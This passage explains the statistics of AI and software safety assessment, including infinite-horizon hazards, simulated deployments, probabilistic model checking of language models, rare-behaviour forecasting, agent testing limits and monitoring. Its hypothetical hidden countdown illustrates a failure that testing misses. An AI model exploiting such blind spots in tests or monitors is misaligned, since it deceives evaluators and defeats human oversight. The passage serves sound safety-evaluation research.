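The *hazard* at a step is the probability that the system fails at that step if it has survived until then. With hazards $h_1,h_2,\ldots$, the system survives for ever with probability

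$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)(1-h_3)\cdots.$$

If every hazard is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the hazards have a finite sum, as they did in the earlier chain with probabilities $1/3^i$. The probability of eventual failure is at most that sum.

A system with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in its first year has a total risk of at most 2 per cent if the risk halves every year. If the risk stays at 1 per cent, the system is certain to fail eventually, and has about an even chance of failing within 69 years. If the risk falls to 1/2 per cent in the second year, 1/3 per cent in the third and so on, the yearly risks add up to infinity and failure is again certain. But only about 7 per cent of such systems would fail in the first 1,000 years, and it would take about 10³⁰ years for half of them to fail. For a real deployment, the risk over its actual lifetime matters far more than whether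 the sum of the yearly risks is finite.

A system's record can show that its risk of catastrophe has fallen, but not that it will keep falling. If the risk halves every year for ten years and then stays at about one in 100,000 per year, the system will eventually fail. Its record during those ten years looks the same as that of a system whose risk keeps halving. Butler and Finelli add that a changing failure rate makes testing harder. The tester has to estimate the rate for every age of the system, each time starting from a state that a system of that age might be in.

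Repairs don't settle the matter either. Bishop and Bloomfield give an upper limit on the expected failure rate of software that starts with *N* faults. A fault with rate $\lambda$ remains undiscovered after *t* hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so it contributes $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the failure rate. This is largest when $\lambda=1/t$, so the total is at most

$$\frac{N}{e\,t}.$$

The limit falls with use, but so slowly that its sum over time is infinite. Each tenfold increase in the horizon adds at most 0.85*N* expected failures. The calculation also assumes that programmers remove each fault after it causes a failure, which is too late if that failure is the catastrophe.

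Arguing convincingly that the sum is finite therefore requires a reason why the hazard will keep falling. One such reason is a certificate, for a model of the system, whose value shrinks on average by a fixed factor per step. Another is permanent shutdown of the physical system. Better software alone may not be enough, because hardware faults or accidents outside the system can keep the hazard above some minimum.

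### Deployments that end at random

Many deployments have no fixed length but will end at some point, for example when the owner replaces the system. Suppose that in each hour the deployment ends with probability *s*, whatever the system has done. The risk to estimate is then the probability that a failure occurs before the deployment ends.

The tester can estimate the risk of catastrophe by simulating the end of the deployment along with everything else. Each run stops either at a failure, which counts as 1, or at the end of the deployment, which counts as 0. This is the random stopping method from 2005 without the weights. It underestimates the probability of eventual failure, but it is right for the risk during the deployment, because a failure that would have come after the end will not happen.

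With *s* = 0.0001, a deployment lasts 10,000 hours on average. If 299 simulated deployments end without a failure, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that a deployment fails with probability at most 1 per cent. The claim doesn't depend on the graph, on $p_{\min}$ or on whether the tester can see the system's state. The simulations cover about 3 million hours of operation in total. About 5 per cent of them last longer than 30,000 hours, and the tester must not cut these short.

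The tester needs to know how long real deployments last. Suppose the system contains a hidden countdown that causes a failure after 60,000 hours. If only one simulated deployment in 400 lasts that long, a tester who runs 299 simulations has a 48 per cent chance of seeing no failure. But if real deployments average 100,000 hours, 55 per cent of them will reach the failure.

A simulated deployment must also end by the same rule as the real one. If operators keep a system for longer when it seems to work well, the simulation has to include that decision. When one deployment ends, another may begin. If a system and each of its successors has an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 100 deployments is about 63 per cent.

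### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three components. A *world model* describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded Safeguarded AI, a research programme that takes a similar approach.

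A specification that limits the probability of catastrophe has to include a time period. To keep the probability below one in a million over ten years, the average risk must be below about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. A certificate whose value rises slightly at each step can still prove a bound over a fixed period. If the deployment has no end date, the verifier needs a certificate whose value doesn't rise at all, or a proof that the system will enter a permanently safe state.

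The proof is also only as good as the world model. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software proofs in 1993, because a proof concerns a formal description and not the product in its real surroundings. Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt matters. Suppose an analysis gives a risk of $10^{-7}$ per mission, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is really $10^{-2}$. The overall risk is then

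$$0.9\times10^{-7}+0.1\times10^{-2}\approx10^{-3},$$

which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where safety assessments made before operation were badly wrong.

### Following a language model's likely outputs

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. A tester with access to these probabilities can calculate the chance of an output without waiting for it to appear. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, use the probabilities to build a Markov chain for each input. Each state is the text so far, and the chain has no loops because every step makes the text longer.

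There are too many possible texts to follow them all. The program drops any next token with a probability below 0.5 per cent, and any text whose total probability falls below 0.0001. It sends their probability to a *sink*, a final state that collects abandoned texts. Another sink collects texts that are still unfinished after 20 tokens, and a third collects those that break the basic rules of the output format. Let *D* be the probability that a text the program followed to its end has some property, *L* the probability in the sink for unlikely texts, and *T* the probability in the sink for unfinished ones. The true probability *x* of a finished, well-formed text with the property then satisfies

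$$D\le x\le D+L+T.$$

This is the earlier accounting for undecided runs, with calculated probabilities instead of sampled ones. Discarding more texts widens the range.

The first experiment used a small model with 53 tokens that plans how to manufacture a part. The researchers tested versions trained on different shares of the data. Every version trained on at least 15 per cent of the data answered all the test questions correctly when it always chose the most likely token. But in the 15 per cent version, an average of 9.3 per cent of the probability went to the sink for unlikely texts, compared with 2.6 per cent in the 70 per cent version. A model that chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities will sometimes produce these unlikely texts.

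Spieker and colleagues also checked whether each plan put shaping before finishing. In a version trained on 1 per cent of the data, the program found a plan, with a probability of 0.35 per cent, that began with grinding, which is a finishing step. In versions trained on 10 per cent or more, no plan that the program followed to its end had the wrong order. The researchers note that this doesn't prove that such plans are impossible. By their formula, the version trained on 70 per cent of the data could produce one up to 2.6 per cent of the time. If a wrong order were a catastrophe, the upper limit on the probability of at least one catastrophe would pass one half after 27 plans. Lowering the threshold for tokens from 0.5 to 0.01 per cent reduced the discarded share only to about 1.9 per cent.

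The second experiment used a model that writes chemical formulas, with 87 million parameters and about 2,700 tokens. Building and checking the chain took almost nine minutes per prompt on average. For the 90 prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, finished outputs had a total probability of 0.248 and valid molecules had 0.084, so about two thirds of the finished outputs, weighted by probability, were chemically invalid. But up to three quarters of the total probability was in the sinks, so the true probability of a valid molecule could be between 0.084 and about 0.84.

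Longer texts make this worse. If the program discards 0.1 per cent of the remaining probability at each token, it follows 98 per cent of the total after 20 tokens, but 37 per cent after 1,000 and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000. Spieker and colleagues have not yet tested outputs much longer than 20 tokens.

### From test queries to a whole deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small set of queries to estimate the risk of an unwanted behaviour over the larger number a model will receive in use. Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with that behaviour. The largest of these probabilities tends to grow with the number of queries, and the paper uses extreme-value statistics to predict how fast.

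For example, suppose the highest probability of producing the behaviour is one in a million among 1,000 queries and one in 100,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, some query among 10 million will produce the behaviour 1 per cent of the time. No test set of practical size could show this directly. The paper suggests that forecasting for billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation.

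The forecast assumes that the test queries are representative. Suppose one real query in 10 million always produces the behaviour, and the others follow the trend. A test with 10,000 queries has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing none of these queries, but a billion real queries will contain about 100. The paper recommends checking whether the data have reached the extreme tail, and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. Its forecasts also apply only to a stated, finite number of queries.

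A tester can also build a Markov chain from records of what a system did and then check the chain. Simple counting gives a probability of zero to any transition that never occurred, including the one that leads to catastrophe. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) instead uses conservative Bayesian inference to estimate the probabilities of catastrophic failure. For instance, an expert might be 90 per cent confident that an unsafe state leads to catastrophe with probability below 0.001. The same method could apply to an AI agent, but the tester would have to group its situations into states such as "reading mail" or "running code". Every situation in a group would then have the same estimated risk, even though the actual risks may be very different.

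### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Its text usually grows as it works, so no state repeats and candidate detection never finds a set of states that a run keeps revisiting. Limiting the length of the text makes the number of states finite but still unmanageably large. Even the manufacturing model with 53 tokens allows about 3 × 10³⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, and any run length calculated in advance grows exponentially with the number of states.

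The smallest transition probability, $p_{\min}$, is no easier to use. A language model normally gives every token a positive probability, which can be very small. With a $p_{\min}$ of $10^{-12}$, candidate detection would need about 7.6 trillion visits to each state. Some systems never choose a token whose probability is below a threshold such as 0.5 per cent, so $p_{\min}$ for token choices is known to be at least 0.005. But ten successive tokens with a probability of 1 per cent each have a combined probability of $10^{-20}$, so a catastrophic sequence of permitted tokens can still be extremely rare. There is also no known lower bound on the probabilities of the responses that people and programs give the agent.

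Much of the state is also hidden. A tester may see the agent's messages but not a file it wrote last month or a change in another program, and either could work like the hidden countdown. Missing details in the records cause further errors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that decides whether to stop a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. If the log records only "four mistakes", an analyst can't tell how many were missed dangers. The paper shows that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

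Developers also change their models, and users change what they ask for. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, and that even an attempted repair can increase the risk by an unknown amount. Old evidence is still useful if there is good reason to think that the new situation is no worse. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 scenarios in a new setting without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises conservative confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899. Further old scenarios add little, because the result also depends on how confident the assessor is that the new setting is no worse than the old one.

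A deployment is usually much larger than the test. If 100,000 copies of an agent run at once, they accumulate a million hours of operation in ten hours. Simulated tests can also be very large, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that other doubts then matter more. One is whether the test environment and the program that evaluates the results can be trusted.

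### Finite horizons and fresh evidence

A defender of testing can reply that a system doesn't need a guarantee for all time before it starts work. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate a *confidence horizon*, the amount of future operation for which the required confidence still holds. An assessor who is 92 per cent confident that a system is free of dangerous faults can be 95 per cent confident that it will have no accident over about five times as much future operation as it has already completed. Each period without an accident extends the horizon.

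In one example, five vehicles operate for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, which gives a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. If the operator then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up this horizon in about ten months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The number of software agents can grow much faster. After a million hours of testing, a horizon of 5 million hours would last 100,000 copies only 50 hours. If they had no accident in that time, the next horizon would be 30 million hours, or 300 hours for the same number of copies.

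These figures depend on 92 per cent confidence that the failure rate is zero. Bishop and colleagues don't expect such confidence for consumer self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning. They suggest using confidence in a very low rate instead, as an approximation for an early, limited period of operation. Without a strong prior belief, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 5 per cent risk of failure over a period only one nineteenth as long as the past record. A regulator could renew permission on these terms each time the system survived, but after 14 renewals the chance that it would have failed at some point is more than half.

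Resets address the growing text and some of the hidden state. If an agent starts each session from the same saved state and stops after a fixed time, every session is a run with a definite outcome. About 3 million sessions without a catastrophe would support an upper limit of one in a million on the risk per session, provided that the test sessions resemble real ones. At that limit, a billion sessions could still produce 1,000 catastrophes. A reset also doesn't undo changes the agent made elsewhere, such as altering a database or sending messages. These changes can affect later sessions, so sessions that are each harmless could together cause a failure.

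Monitoring can provide warnings before a catastrophe. Suppose there are at least 100 near misses for every catastrophe. A million hours without a near miss then implies, with 95 per cent confidence, a catastrophe rate of at most about three per 100 million hours. That limit is a hundred times lower than the one from a million hours without a catastrophe. But the assessor needs evidence for the ratio of 100, and some catastrophes may have no warning signs. When a monitor intervenes, it also changes what happens next. As Salako and Muhammad note, a safe outcome after a vehicle brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary, so the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened if the vehicle hadn't braked.
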